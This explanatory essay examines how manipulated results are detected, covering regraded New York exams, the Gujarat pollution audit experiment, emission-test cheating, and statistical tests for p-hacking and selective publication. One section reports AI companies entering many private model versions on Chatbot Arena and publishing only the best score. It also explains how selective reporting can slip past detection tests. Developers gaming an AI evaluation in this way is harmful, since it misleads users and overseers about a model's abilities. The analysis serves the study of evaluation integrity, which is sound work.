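The most informative comparison is between 2011 and 2012, when some schools switched to central grading. The share of raised marks fell by 16.8 percentage points in those schools and by 0.7 points in the others, which faced the same state rules and publicity. Schools joined the first group through networks they had picked themselves, rather than being assigned at random as in the experiment on pollution audit rules in Gujarat. However, the two groups' pupils had similar earlier test scores.

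The cause of the larger drop in 2011 is less clear. The ban on regrading came a few months after the newspaper stories, and the city had announced audits of schools with suspicious marks. Some teachers may have stopped raising marks because they expected someone to check. No school combined central grading with the old regrading rule, so nobody knows whether central grading alone would have been enough.

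One-sided checking also returned in other forms. In 2012, city officials regraded papers just over the pass mark from 60 schools and found wrongful passes at 14 of them. Some of these would have come from honest disagreement between graders, because officials regraded only passes. Regrading only failures produces extra passes in the same way. When central grading reached every school in 2013, Chalkbeat reported that one high school was preparing to appeal all its failing marks. Under state rules, a school needed special permission to appeal for more than 5 per cent of its test-takers.

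### Why did teachers raise the marks?

Schools had a motive to raise pass rates, which affected their standing under the federal No Child Left Behind law. From 2007 the city also gave each high school a grade from A to F and could close those that did badly. The city's Independent Budget Office found that the share of maths exams with a score of exactly 65 rose from 3.8 to 8.3 per cent between 2006 and 2009, and Chalkbeat linked the rise to this pressure. But the state was replacing the 55 threshold with 65 in the same years, so the spike at 65 would have grown even if teachers had cared only about whether students earned diplomas.

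Dee and colleagues found little sign that pressure on schools mattered. Teachers raised about 60 per cent of near misses before either system existed, compared with 42 per cent between 2008 and 2010. They raised 43.4 per cent at schools that the city had graded D or F, and 42.1 per cent at those with an A or B. There was even a spike among younger pupils who took Regents exams in middle schools, where results did not count towards the school's rating.

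A randomised experiment offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Teachers there raised 41.3 per cent of near misses, slightly fewer than the 44.2 per cent in schools without the bonus. This is only limited evidence that teachers were not motivated by money, because the bonus also had no effect on attendance or achievement and may have been too weak to change what they did.

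Raising marks seems to have been a habit of groups of teachers more than of whole schools. A school that raised many marks in one history exam usually did so in the other, which the same teachers probably graded, but the link between most other pairs of subjects was weak. The practice also persisted in a department when its teachers stayed and mostly faded when they all left.

Dee and colleagues conclude, mainly by ruling out other motives, that teachers probably wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Their data don't include the original marks or the graders' names. A paper would have moved from 64 to 65 whether the teacher found a missed point, invented one out of kindness or obeyed a principal's order. A city official told Chalkbeat that the spike might have come from "well-meaning people making sure kids have the best chance to graduate". One Bronx teacher told the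 New York Times that her school made her reread borderline papers, but that she gave no points when she couldn't find any.

Multiple-choice exams leave less room for generous judgement. The June 2001 chemistry exam was entirely multiple-choice, yet 645 pupils scored 65 and only 294 scored 64. In an advanced maths exam with open-ended questions that month, 1,058 pupils scored 65 and 26 scored 64. The chemistry marks suggest that some teachers were willing to change answers or miscount them, but Dee and colleagues treat this evidence cautiously because it comes from only one exam.

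## Pollution audits in Gujarat: reported readings checked against independent ones

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the private auditors who tested their pollution, and wanted readings below a legal limit. The auditors therefore had a financial stake in the results, unlike New York's teachers, who had no obvious one in the marks they raised. An AI developer that pays an outside firm to test its model for dangerous abilities creates a conflict of interest similar to the auditors'. In Gujarat, economists sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Their readings showed roughly what honest testing would have reported, so the economists didn't need to estimate it from a curve.

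Farmers sued the state in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the Gujarat High Court responded by ordering audits of heavily polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board can strike off auditors who file false reports.

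By 2009, the Board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Since plants paid much less than this, many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

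### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The research team chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
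- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges backchecked a random fifth of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

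To measure accuracy, the team calculated a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

They then averaged the scores for water pollutants and for air pollutants, and took the mean of the two averages. Emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading will be higher than the backcheck for some plants and lower for others. Averaging tends to cancel out these differences but not consistent under-reporting.

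Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked some plants that had kept the old system. Nobody had told the auditors that this might happen, and the results affected neither their pay nor the Board's decisions.

### The bunching was in the reports but not in the air

Particulate matter, the soot and dust in a boiler's exhaust, shows the misreporting most clearly. The limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the passing side is below it. These are the readings for 74 plants under the old system:

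| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 15 plants (20%) | 16 plants (22%) |
| 75% to 100% of the limit | 54 plants (73%) | 14 plants (19%) |
| Over the limit | 5 plants (7%) | 44 plants (59%) |

Auditors put 40 more plants than the engineers did in the band just below the limit and 39 fewer above the limit. The two differences nearly cancel out, as the extra and missing papers did in the New York exams.

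The engineers' readings were widely spread, and most were over the limit. This is evidence against two innocent explanations for the bunching that Duflo and colleagues consider. The first is that plants might do only enough to stay just under the limit, because cleaning exhaust costs money, although their emissions vary too much for them to hit a target exactly. The second is that industry might have persuaded the government to set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In both cases the emissions themselves would cluster just below 150, and the engineers would have found the cluster too.

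The auditors and engineers measured on different days, but day-to-day variation can't explain the difference. If both groups had measured honestly, a plant's two readings might have differed, but the two histograms would have looked about the same.

Because auditors arranged their visits in advance, a plant could also have prepared by running its filters harder or its boiler more gently that day. Emissions would then have been higher at the unannounced backcheck even if the auditor's reading was correct. The backchecks at old-system plants cannot exclude this on their own. However, plants in the new system also knew when the auditor was coming, and they had more reason to prepare because they could no longer choose a lenient one. Their auditors still reported far more readings over the limit.

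### The same auditors reported differently

The new system removed most of the false reports across eight air and water pollutants. The table compares the auditors' reports with the backchecks, using the study's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Within the limit, new system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |
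| 75% to 100% of the limit, old system | 36.7% | 9.7% | 27.0 points |
| 75% to 100% of the limit, new system | 17.9% | 9.4% | 8.5 points |

Under the old system, about 44 per cent of readings should have been reported as over the limit, but auditors falsely reported roughly two-thirds of those as compliant. The new system reduced the gap in reported compliance by about 80 per cent.

Some bunching remained under the new system. Auditors reported particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit at 39 per cent of plants, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks. A research summary by Duflo and colleagues describes the reports as still bunching "a little", which seems to understate a gap of 25 percentage points.

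The old-system plants in these comparisons were not a random sample, because Duflo and colleagues favoured plants whose auditors also worked under the new system. But they look typical, since 83 per cent of readings in all the reports that old-system plants filed over the two years were within the limit, close to the 84.5 per cent in the sample. About 30 per cent of plants filed no report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. When the team reweighted the data to make the plants that filed reports resemble the full set of plants, the estimated fall in false compliance shrank from 23 to 19 percentage points.

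Individual audit firms reported differently under the new system, so it did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Nine firms worked under both systems in 2009 and 15 did in 2010, which let the team compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. These firms evidently knew how to report a violation, and did so more often when the plant wasn't their customer and someone might check their readings.

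### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment cannot separate the effect of who pays the auditor from the effects of random assignment, higher fees and backchecks, because every plant in the new system got all four changes. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change alone, and they argue that some would probably fail alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Backchecks alone would have to overcome the same incentive. If fees rose without checks, auditors could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing readings.

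Accuracy pay is the only part of the new system with some separate evidence, because it started a year later than the rest. Reported pollution at new-system plants fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to old-system plants when accuracy pay began in 2010. Auditors may have reported more truthfully because their pay now depended on accuracy.

But that comparison is not randomised, and it is valid only if the earlier trend would have continued. The number of audit firms working in the new system also rose from 18 to 27 between the two years, so some of the jump could reflect a different mix of auditors. The old-system plants had no backchecks in 2009, so the team could compare only what auditors reported in the two years, not how accurate those reports were.

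Duflo and colleagues also found what they call tentative evidence that backchecks mattered. Near the end of the study, auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after engineers had recently backchecked one of their clients. The auditors may have realised that checks were now possible at old-system plants too.

The uncertainty matters in practice because Gujarat left out the backchecks, and nobody has shown that the reform works without them. According to 3ie, the Board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks by academics in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission. The reform that took effect in January 2015 included only random assignment and fixed fees. As of 2019, officials were still examining the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. None of them explained why, though 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or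 the influence of existing auditors, may have played a part.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave audit fees to later guidelines. The rules still list audits that a company itself assigns among auditors' duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. They make a designated agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance, but don't list repeat measurements among its duties. According to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, the government gave the Council this role in March 2026. In late May, the Council was still announcing that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

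### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

More truthful reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. The average reading was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28 per cent reduction.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely high readings at old-system plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the high readings were real, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

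The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, a change that chance could explain. The Board's penalties may explain why the rise was so small. The Board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found a plant emitting up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where they found emissions above ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor, while those slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on filters.

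### Why not report a very low number?

An auditor who invents a reading can put it far below the limit as easily as just under it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a narrow pass was less conspicuous. An official might question a report of almost no soot from a plant with an old boiler and no filter. Cost may also have mattered, since a credible report of very clean air requires proper sampling and documentation. A figure slightly under the limit avoided that expense, and some auditors may have reported one even for plants that were much cleaner.

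Cheating on car emission tests in New York State left a different pattern. Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, studied private garages that had reason to pass customers' cars, because drivers tend to return to garages that pass them. On 1 April 2003, the state tightened its limits for two pollutants. Among cars from model years 1983 to 1990, the share of first tests that fell between the old and new limits dropped from 14.5 per cent in the three months before the change to 5.9 per cent in the three months after. The share that met the new limits rose from 70.8 to 79.1 per cent.

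The results changed within hours of the new limits taking effect. Repairs made in advance would have caused a more gradual change, and drivers had little reason to pay for them because a retest after a failure and repair was free. Pierce and Snyder could therefore test advance repairs as an innocent explanation without measuring any car again.

The extra passes were mostly at very low emission levels, so there was a jump at the limit but no pile-up just below it. The testing machine sent its readings to the state electronically, so a garage couldn't just write down a number, but it could connect the machine to a cleaner car and have that car's emissions recorded instead. Inspectors could also abort a first test up to twice without reporting it, which let them see that a car was likely to fail before deciding what to do.

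Garages in Mexico City used the same trick. Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, detected it by looking for consecutive tests that were suspiciously alike:

reading = γ × previous reading in the same lane + effects of the car's age, size and other features

If each car provides its own exhaust, γ should be close to zero, since one customer's emissions are unrelated to the next one's. If a technician uses one clean car for several customers, γ is positive. Similar cars might happen to arrive together, so Oliva also accounted for tests in neighbouring lanes. The readings showed signs of substitution at 63 of the city's 80 test centres. Oliva estimates that at least 9.6 per cent of owners of older cars paid a bribe, typically around $20. A search for bunching near the limit could easily have missed the substitution, because the clean car's emissions may be far below the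 limit.

### If regulators began to look for bunching

Mexico City's experience suggests that cheaters change their methods when a regulator starts checking for one. Some mechanics temporarily adjusted engines to pass the test. In 2002, the authorities began checking for other gases that reveal this tampering, and signs of it became rarer. But according to Oliva, cheating continued, mostly with donor cars.

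Gujarat's auditors could have adapted even more easily, because they only had to write different numbers. Suppose they had reported the 30 compliant plants in the particulate sample honestly and given 39 of the 44 violators invented readings spread evenly between 50 and 150. The share of plants just below the limit would have fallen from 73 to 39 per cent, the same as under the new system, but the auditors would have reported no additional violations.

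A density discontinuity test might still detect this, because very few readings would lie just above the limit. But auditors could also remove the jump by reducing every reading by the same proportion. With a 40 per cent cut, they would report 144 for a plant emitting 240 and 180 for one emitting 300. The histogram would be a compressed version of the histogram of true readings, with no break at 150. The results would also look more believable, because some plants would still fail.

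If the Board had penalised every plant reported just below the limit, it would have punished some that were complying, since the engineers did find 14 of the 74 plants in that range.

Backchecks don't have these weaknesses. A repeat measurement at the plant emitting 240 will still give a figure of around 240, no matter how an auditor spreads the invented numbers. Auditors who know about the policy still can't evade it, as long as they don't know which readings the engineers will repeat. If each report has an independent one-in-five chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invents ten reports has an 89 per cent chance of at least one check.

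Another option is to stop the tested party from controlling the measurement. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, found that reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine dust in the air, rose by 35 per cent in Chinese cities as soon as monitoring became automatic. But the New York and Mexico City tests already used machines, and inspectors cheated by testing a different car. Backchecks also depend on the people who carry them out. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the study had lasted longer than two years.

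## Choosing the best of many results without leaving a bunch

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who had a legal limit to stay under, a company that wants the highest possible score has no threshold to aim for. It can still mislead people by running several tests and reporting only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote, became the subject of a dispute about this practice. Visitors to the site type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57 per cent of the votes between them.

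*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had entered several unreleased versions of a model under code names and could then publish only the best score. The published scores could not have exposed this because there was no fixed threshold for them to bunch at. A model's rank depends on its rivals' scores, which keep changing. Singh and colleagues instead collected about 5,800 of the Arena's contests between January and March 2025, and recorded which models took part and how they answered questions about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

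### How much could a company gain?

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private versions' scores, so they estimated the gain by simulation. With 20 versions, the best one scored about 50 points more than a single version would on average. LMArena, which operates the Arena, disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, putting the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes. It also objected to Singh and colleagues' original estimate of more than 100 points, which came from bell curves with an arbitrary spread. Their list of main findings still gives about 100 points for 10 versions, which contradicts their later figure of 50 points for 20.

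The two sides were partly measuring different things. A company that picks the top scorer may get a version that voters really prefer, or one that was merely lucky. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that finding the better version is part of a leaderboard's job and that only the luck is a bias. If all k versions are equally good, the expected gain from luck is

gain = s × m(k)

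where s is the standard error of one version's score and m(k) is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard bell curve. That average is 0.56 for two draws, 1.87 for 20, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

LMArena's 11 points for 50 versions therefore imply a standard error of about 5. Singh and colleagues entered some models of their own, whose scores had standard errors of about 11, probably because they received fewer votes. With 27 equally good versions, luck would add about 10 points if the standard error were 5 and about 22 if it were 11. The simulated gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27, much larger than either standard error, so most of that gain must come from real differences between the versions.

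Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, as the gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But a developer who reports only the best of many results benefits from this kind of chance variation. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so part of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

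The effect of luck on an Arena score shrinks after release because people keep voting. If a version's score was 10 points too high after 3,000 votes, the error should shrink to about 1 point by 30,000. That doesn't help readers who see the score on launch day. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

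Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the Arena. The operators were defending their own product. The Decoder reports that the operators called testing before release a legitimate way to find the version users like best. They also say any company may do it and that their policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

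### The larger of two results

The Arena's scores had no threshold, but best-of-many reporting can be impossible to detect even where there is one. Faridani proves this with a simple case. As before, an honest result is a true effect H plus noise Z. Suppose that both follow a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each researcher measures the same effect twice, with independent noise, and always reports the larger result:

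reported result = H + max(Z₁, Z₂)

Now imagine another literature, in which everyone runs one test and reports it honestly, but the true effects are larger. Each true effect is the larger of two independent draws, A and B, from a standard bell curve:

honest result = max(A, B) + Z

Both formulas add one draw from a standard bell curve to the larger of two other such draws. The two literatures therefore have exactly the same distribution of results, and no one can tell them apart, however much data they collect. They differ only in which part is the true effect and which is the noise.

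In the first literature, the average true effect is zero and 8.3 per cent of single results would exceed 1.96. Reporting the larger of two results raises that share to 14.1 per cent. The honest literature has the same share above 1.96, but its average true effect is 0.56 standard errors. An analyst who assumed the first literature was honest would therefore infer an average benefit of 0.56 standard errors when the true average is zero. If the passing side were below the threshold, the same proof would apply to researchers who always report the smaller result.

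### How varied the true effects must be

Best-of-many reporting is easier to detect when all the true effects are the same. Suppose that no drug works and every researcher reports the best of eight independent trials. The reported z-statistics cluster around 1.42 with a variance of only 0.37, and their distribution has no jump at 1.96 and no surplus beside it. Honest reporting can't produce a variance this low, because sampling noise alone has a variance of 1 and differences between true effects can only add to it.

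If the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, reporting only the best of many results becomes undetectable. The reported results then average about 1.9, and their entire distribution matches what honest reporting would produce if the true effects were much larger.

Faridani extends the proof to k results whose noise has a correlation of ρ. The largest of the k noise terms equals their average plus the amount by which the largest exceeds that average. These two parts are independent, and the average follows a bell curve with variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. Suppose the true effects also contain a bell-curve component with variance s², in addition to any other differences between them. The bell-curve parts of the reported result then have a combined variance of

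s² + ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

If this is at least 1, an honest explanation is available. Exactly 1 of the variance can be ordinary noise, and everything left over can be differences between true effects. Rearranging gives the condition under which nobody can detect the practice:

s² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

The table shows the smallest standard deviation s that satisfies the condition, measured in standard errors.

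| Correlation between results | Best of 2 | Best of 8 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh data each time) | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 (small changes to one analysis) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

A bell-curve component with a standard deviation of one standard error is enough to hide the choice, however many results a researcher chooses from. A choice among highly correlated results is easier to hide but less useful to a cheat. The best of eight independent results is on average 1.42 standard errors too high, compared with 0.45 when the correlation is 0.9.

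A wide spread of true effects isn't guaranteed to hide the selection unless it includes such a component. For example, if half of all drugs had a true effect of exactly 0 and the other half exactly 3, reporting the best of eight results would produce two humps, each narrower than noise would make it under honest reporting.

### The same number of passes, with and without a jump

Whether choosing among several results leaves a jump at the threshold depends on the researcher's rule for choosing, not on how many false passes it creates. Suppose two researchers can each run up to eight independent trials of a useless drug. One stops at the first z-statistic above 1.96 and reports it, or reports the last result if none exceeds 1.96. The other always runs all eight trials and reports the largest z-statistic. Each has an 18 per cent chance of reporting a pass, because both do so whenever at least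 one of the eight results would exceed 1.96.

If every researcher retested after failing, the density of results just above 1.96 would be at least eight times the density just below it. Always reporting the strongest result leaves no jump, because that rule doesn't use the threshold. Researchers who want only a bare pass are therefore easier to detect than those who always want the strongest possible result, even though both groups get false passes equally often.

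### Choosing the smallest standard error

A researcher can also report the estimate honestly but choose the smallest of several standard errors, since many datasets allow more than one way of calculating it. In a study of schoolchildren, for instance, treating classmates' outcomes as independent usually gives a smaller standard error than allowing for their shared teacher. Choosing the smaller one raises the absolute z-statistic without changing the estimate.

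Suppose that no effect in a literature is real, and everybody reports a standard error half the correct size. Each z-statistic is then twice what it should be:

T = 2Z

The distribution of reported results has a variance of 4. Honestly reported results would have an identical distribution if their noise had a variance of 1 and the true effects followed a bell curve around zero with a variance of 3. About 33 per cent of the results are significant instead of 5 per cent, but the literature looks as if it were honestly reported and contained many large effects, some positive and some negative.

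Faridani proves that this concealment works for any distribution of true effects if the available standard errors don't depend on the noise in the estimate. It works because the researcher always prefers the smallest standard error, as in a two-sided test. In a one-sided test, where only positive estimates count in the drug's favour, a researcher with a negative estimate would prefer the largest standard error, since it makes the result look less bad. Elliott and colleagues show that this creates a break in the distribution at an estimate of zero, where the p-value is 0.5, so an analyst who looked only near 0.05 would miss it.

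Elliott and colleagues simulated researchers who tried one standard error after another and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05. The simulated results formed a sharp spike just below 0.05, because each change of standard error moved the p-value only slightly.

### Publishing what is probably true

Selective publication can be equally hard to detect. Suppose an editor knows how true effects are distributed in a field and wants to publish studies of drugs that help. The editor calculates the posterior probability that each drug's true effect is positive, given the reported result, and publishes the study with that probability. If true effects follow a standard bell curve, a study has a 92 per cent chance of publication when its z-statistic is 2, a 50 per cent chance when it is 0, and a 24 per cent chance when it is −1.

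Let f(t) be the density of all submitted results and f_pos(t) the density of honest results from drugs that really help. Bayes' rule gives

f(t) × P(H > 0 | t) = P(H > 0) × f_pos(t)

The left side is the density of submissions multiplied by the chance of publication. The right side is an honest distribution multiplied by a constant. The published results therefore have exactly the distribution that honest reporting would produce if every drug in the journal helped, even though a third of them come from drugs that do harm. Harmful drugs get published because the editor can judge only by the noisy result.

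Faridani's editor doesn't create a jump because the chance of publication rises gradually, whereas an editor who published every study whose expected effect exceeded some minimum would create one. Knowing each study's true standard error doesn't help the analyst if the editor also knows it and follows the same kind of gradual rule.

Real editors are unlikely to follow this rule exactly, because it requires knowing the distribution of true effects. But the example shows that a bias of this size can leave no trace in a histogram of reported results, so nobody can use the histogram alone to set an upper limit on how much selective reporting has exaggerated a literature's effects. A lower limit is possible, and Faridani credits the economist Nikolay Kudrin with a method for estimating the minimum share of published results that selective reporting has affected.

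### When only a few researchers select

Even practices that leave a jump become undetectable if few enough people use them. With n results, the random error in the share that falls in any part of the histogram is roughly proportional to 1/√n. If a tenth of all results should fall in a band, chance typically moves that share by about 1.5 percentage points with 400 results and by 0.15 points with 40,000.

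If the share of selective reporters also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the collection grows, their effect on the histogram stays about as large as the random error. That alone would make them hard to detect, and Faridani shows that in this case no test can do better than guessing, as long as the true effects are spread over a continuous range.

The analyst doesn't know the true effects, so any distribution that honest reporting could produce has to count as innocent. If 1 per cent of researchers report the better of two results, the histogram changes in almost the same way as it would if true effects were slightly larger. Even a tiny jump is so close to some smooth curve from honest reporting that the analyst can't tell the two apart from the data. A valid test must rarely reject such honest curves, say at most 5 per cent of the time, so it will also reject at most about 5 per cent of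 the time when the small distortion is real.

The value of 1/√n is 5 per cent for 400 results and 1 per cent for 10,000. These figures show how the problem scales but are not exact limits, because the proof concerns what happens as n grows without bound. If the share of selective reporters is large, however, and their practice leaves any trace, a suitable test will eventually detect it as results accumulate.

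### How often the usual tests detect selection

Elliott and colleagues used simulations to measure how well the usual tests detect strategic testing with a realistic amount of data. Each simulated collection started with 5,000 p-values from studies of effects that did not exist. Half the researchers were honest, while the rest tried several analyses and either stopped at the first significant result or always reported the smallest p-value. The tests used only p-values up to 0.15, as the team had done with real data.

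The table shows how often two of the tests detected a problem. The combined shape test checks that the p-curve never rises, that it flattens as it falls, and that it stays below the upper limits for honest results. A test with no ability to detect the problem would reject about 5 per cent of the time. In the last column, journals were also ten times as likely to publish significant results as insignificant ones.

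| What the researchers varied | Which result they reported | Combined shape test | Density discontinuity test | Density discontinuity test, with publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control variables | First significant | 70% | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| Control variables | Smallest p-value | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Instruments | First significant | 95% | 19% | 99% |
| Instruments | Smallest p-value | 14% | 4% | 97% |
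| Standard errors in data over time | First significant | 22% | 15% | 99% |
| Standard errors in data over time | Smallest p-value | 8% | 4% | 92% |

"First significant" slightly simplifies the searches over control variables and instruments. In those searches, researchers took the smallest p-value from each round and stopped after the first round that produced a significant one.

When half the researchers always chose the best of several regressions with different control variables, neither test detected it. The density discontinuity test had little chance of detecting the practice in any of the "smallest p-value" rows, because choosing the smallest p-value leaves no break at 0.05. The combined shape test can detect some of these choices by checking the upper limits, but it did noticeably better than guessing only when researchers chose among instruments. Elliott and colleagues found that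 this test performed better when the researchers had more analyses to choose from.

With publication bias (last column), the density discontinuity test rejected at least 92 per cent of the time, even when the researchers' own choices left no break. The journals' preference created almost all of the evidence in those cases, so a reader could easily misinterpret a rejection as evidence of strategic testing.

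Publication bias can be gradual, with the chance of publication falling smoothly as the p-value rises. For control variables, the density discontinuity test caught researchers who stopped at significance 17 per cent of the time under this bias, down from 26 per cent without it. But the combined shape test then rejected every time, because the p-curve had become too steep for honest results. Smooth selection can therefore be detected, although Faridani's editor escapes detection because the chance of publication follows one particular formula.

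### The projection test

Most of these tests look for a particular symptom, such as a jump or a rising p-curve. Faridani's projection test instead asks whether any honest literature could have produced the reported distribution. A computer searches through possible distributions of true effects, adds ordinary noise to each, and finds the one that comes closest to the reported results. The squared distance between the reported density f and an honest density h is

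distance² = ∫ [f(t) − h(t)]² φ(t − 1.96) dt

The bell curve φ(t − 1.96) gives most weight to differences near the significance threshold, where Faridani expects selective reporting to matter most. In practice, the computer builds the honest densities from about 3,000 possible true values and compares a few dozen summary numbers instead of the full curves.

Even honestly reported results never match a smooth curve exactly, so the test has to allow for chance. It repeatedly draws new samples from the same articles, keeping each article's results together, to work out how large a distance chance could produce. It rejects honest reporting if the actual distance is larger.

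In the example of eight trials of a useless drug, every honest curve is too wide to fit, so the distance stays above zero however much data there is. In the example of reporting the larger of two results, an honest curve fits perfectly, so the distance is zero. Given enough data, the projection test will detect any practice that the distribution can reveal, which nobody had proved for an earlier test. Like any valid test, the projection test can't detect a practice if honest testing could fully explain the results.

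The approach also handles rounding well, which had caused the argument over false spikes in economics. Faridani calculates the greatest distance that rounding could create and counts a rejection only if the measured distance exceeds it.

### Economics and medicine compared

Faridani applied the test to 19,155 t-statistics from 641 articles in leading economics journals, using data that Brodeur, Cook and Heyes collected for the 2020 version of *Methods Matter*. The medical data, from the Cochrane database, covered 17,680 outcomes from 5,310 randomised trials with at least 100 patients each. The table gives the test's p-values, shown as ranges where four ways of handling rounded numbers gave different results. Some economics articles used more than one method.

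| Data | Results | Articles or trials | p-value | p-value without extra weight near 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics: randomised trials | 6,795 | 141 | below 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Economics: instrumental variables | 4,619 | 263 | below 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Economics: difference-in-differences | 4,966 | 218 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Economics: regression discontinuity | 2,775 | 80 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.20–0.26 |
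| Medicine: Cochrane trials | 17,680 | 5,310 | 0.99 | 0.48–0.54 |

All four kinds of economics research showed distortions that chance could not easily explain. Rounding could account for less than a tenth of the measured distortion. Seven older tests detected no distortion in the same data after the usual correction for rounding.

The evidence is strongest for randomised trials and instrumental variables. For the other two methods, it disappears when the test gives the most weight to z-statistics near zero instead of near 1.96. Faridani argues that this is unsurprising because few people have a reason to distort results near zero. Still, the findings for those two methods depend on which z-statistics the test weights most.

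The result for randomised trials complicates earlier comparisons, which treated trials as the cleanest method. If trial results are also distorted, comparing another method with trials shows only how much more distorted that method's results are.

The medical result at least shows that the test doesn't reject every large dataset. Cochrane's reviewers try to include unpublished and little-known results, which should reduce the effect of selective publication. Faridani also recalculated the z-statistics from each patient group's averages and standard deviations, so misreporting only the p-value would not have affected them. The medical result doesn't contradict the jump among smaller drug companies' phase III trials, which came from a different dataset.

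To see what the test could have missed, Faridani simulated cheating with the real medical data. Each simulated collection contained 1,500 trials that had measured at least two outcomes. In an honest trial, researchers reported one outcome chosen in advance. In a dishonest one, they either reported the most significant of up to eight outcomes or switched to a more significant outcome only if the planned one had failed.

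When every trial switched only after a failure, the projection test detected it 99 per cent of the time. When every trial reported its most significant outcome, it did so 71 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on how Faridani handled rounding. It raised a false alarm in 2 to 3 per cent of honest collections. Older tests detected the choice of the most significant outcome at most about 5 per cent of the time, and switching after a failure at most 14 per cent of the time.

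### What a rejection or a non-rejection justifies

If the projection test rejects, honest reporting of valid tests is very unlikely to have produced the distribution, whatever the true effects are. Like the older tests, it can't distinguish p-hacking from publication bias. The test could also reject without any selection if many t-statistics were badly calculated, though Faridani points out that this would be just as worrying for anyone relying on the research.

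A rejection doesn't measure the harm either. An obvious jump can appear when only a modest share of researchers retest, while false positives can increase more than sixfold without leaving a jump if everybody shops for standard errors.

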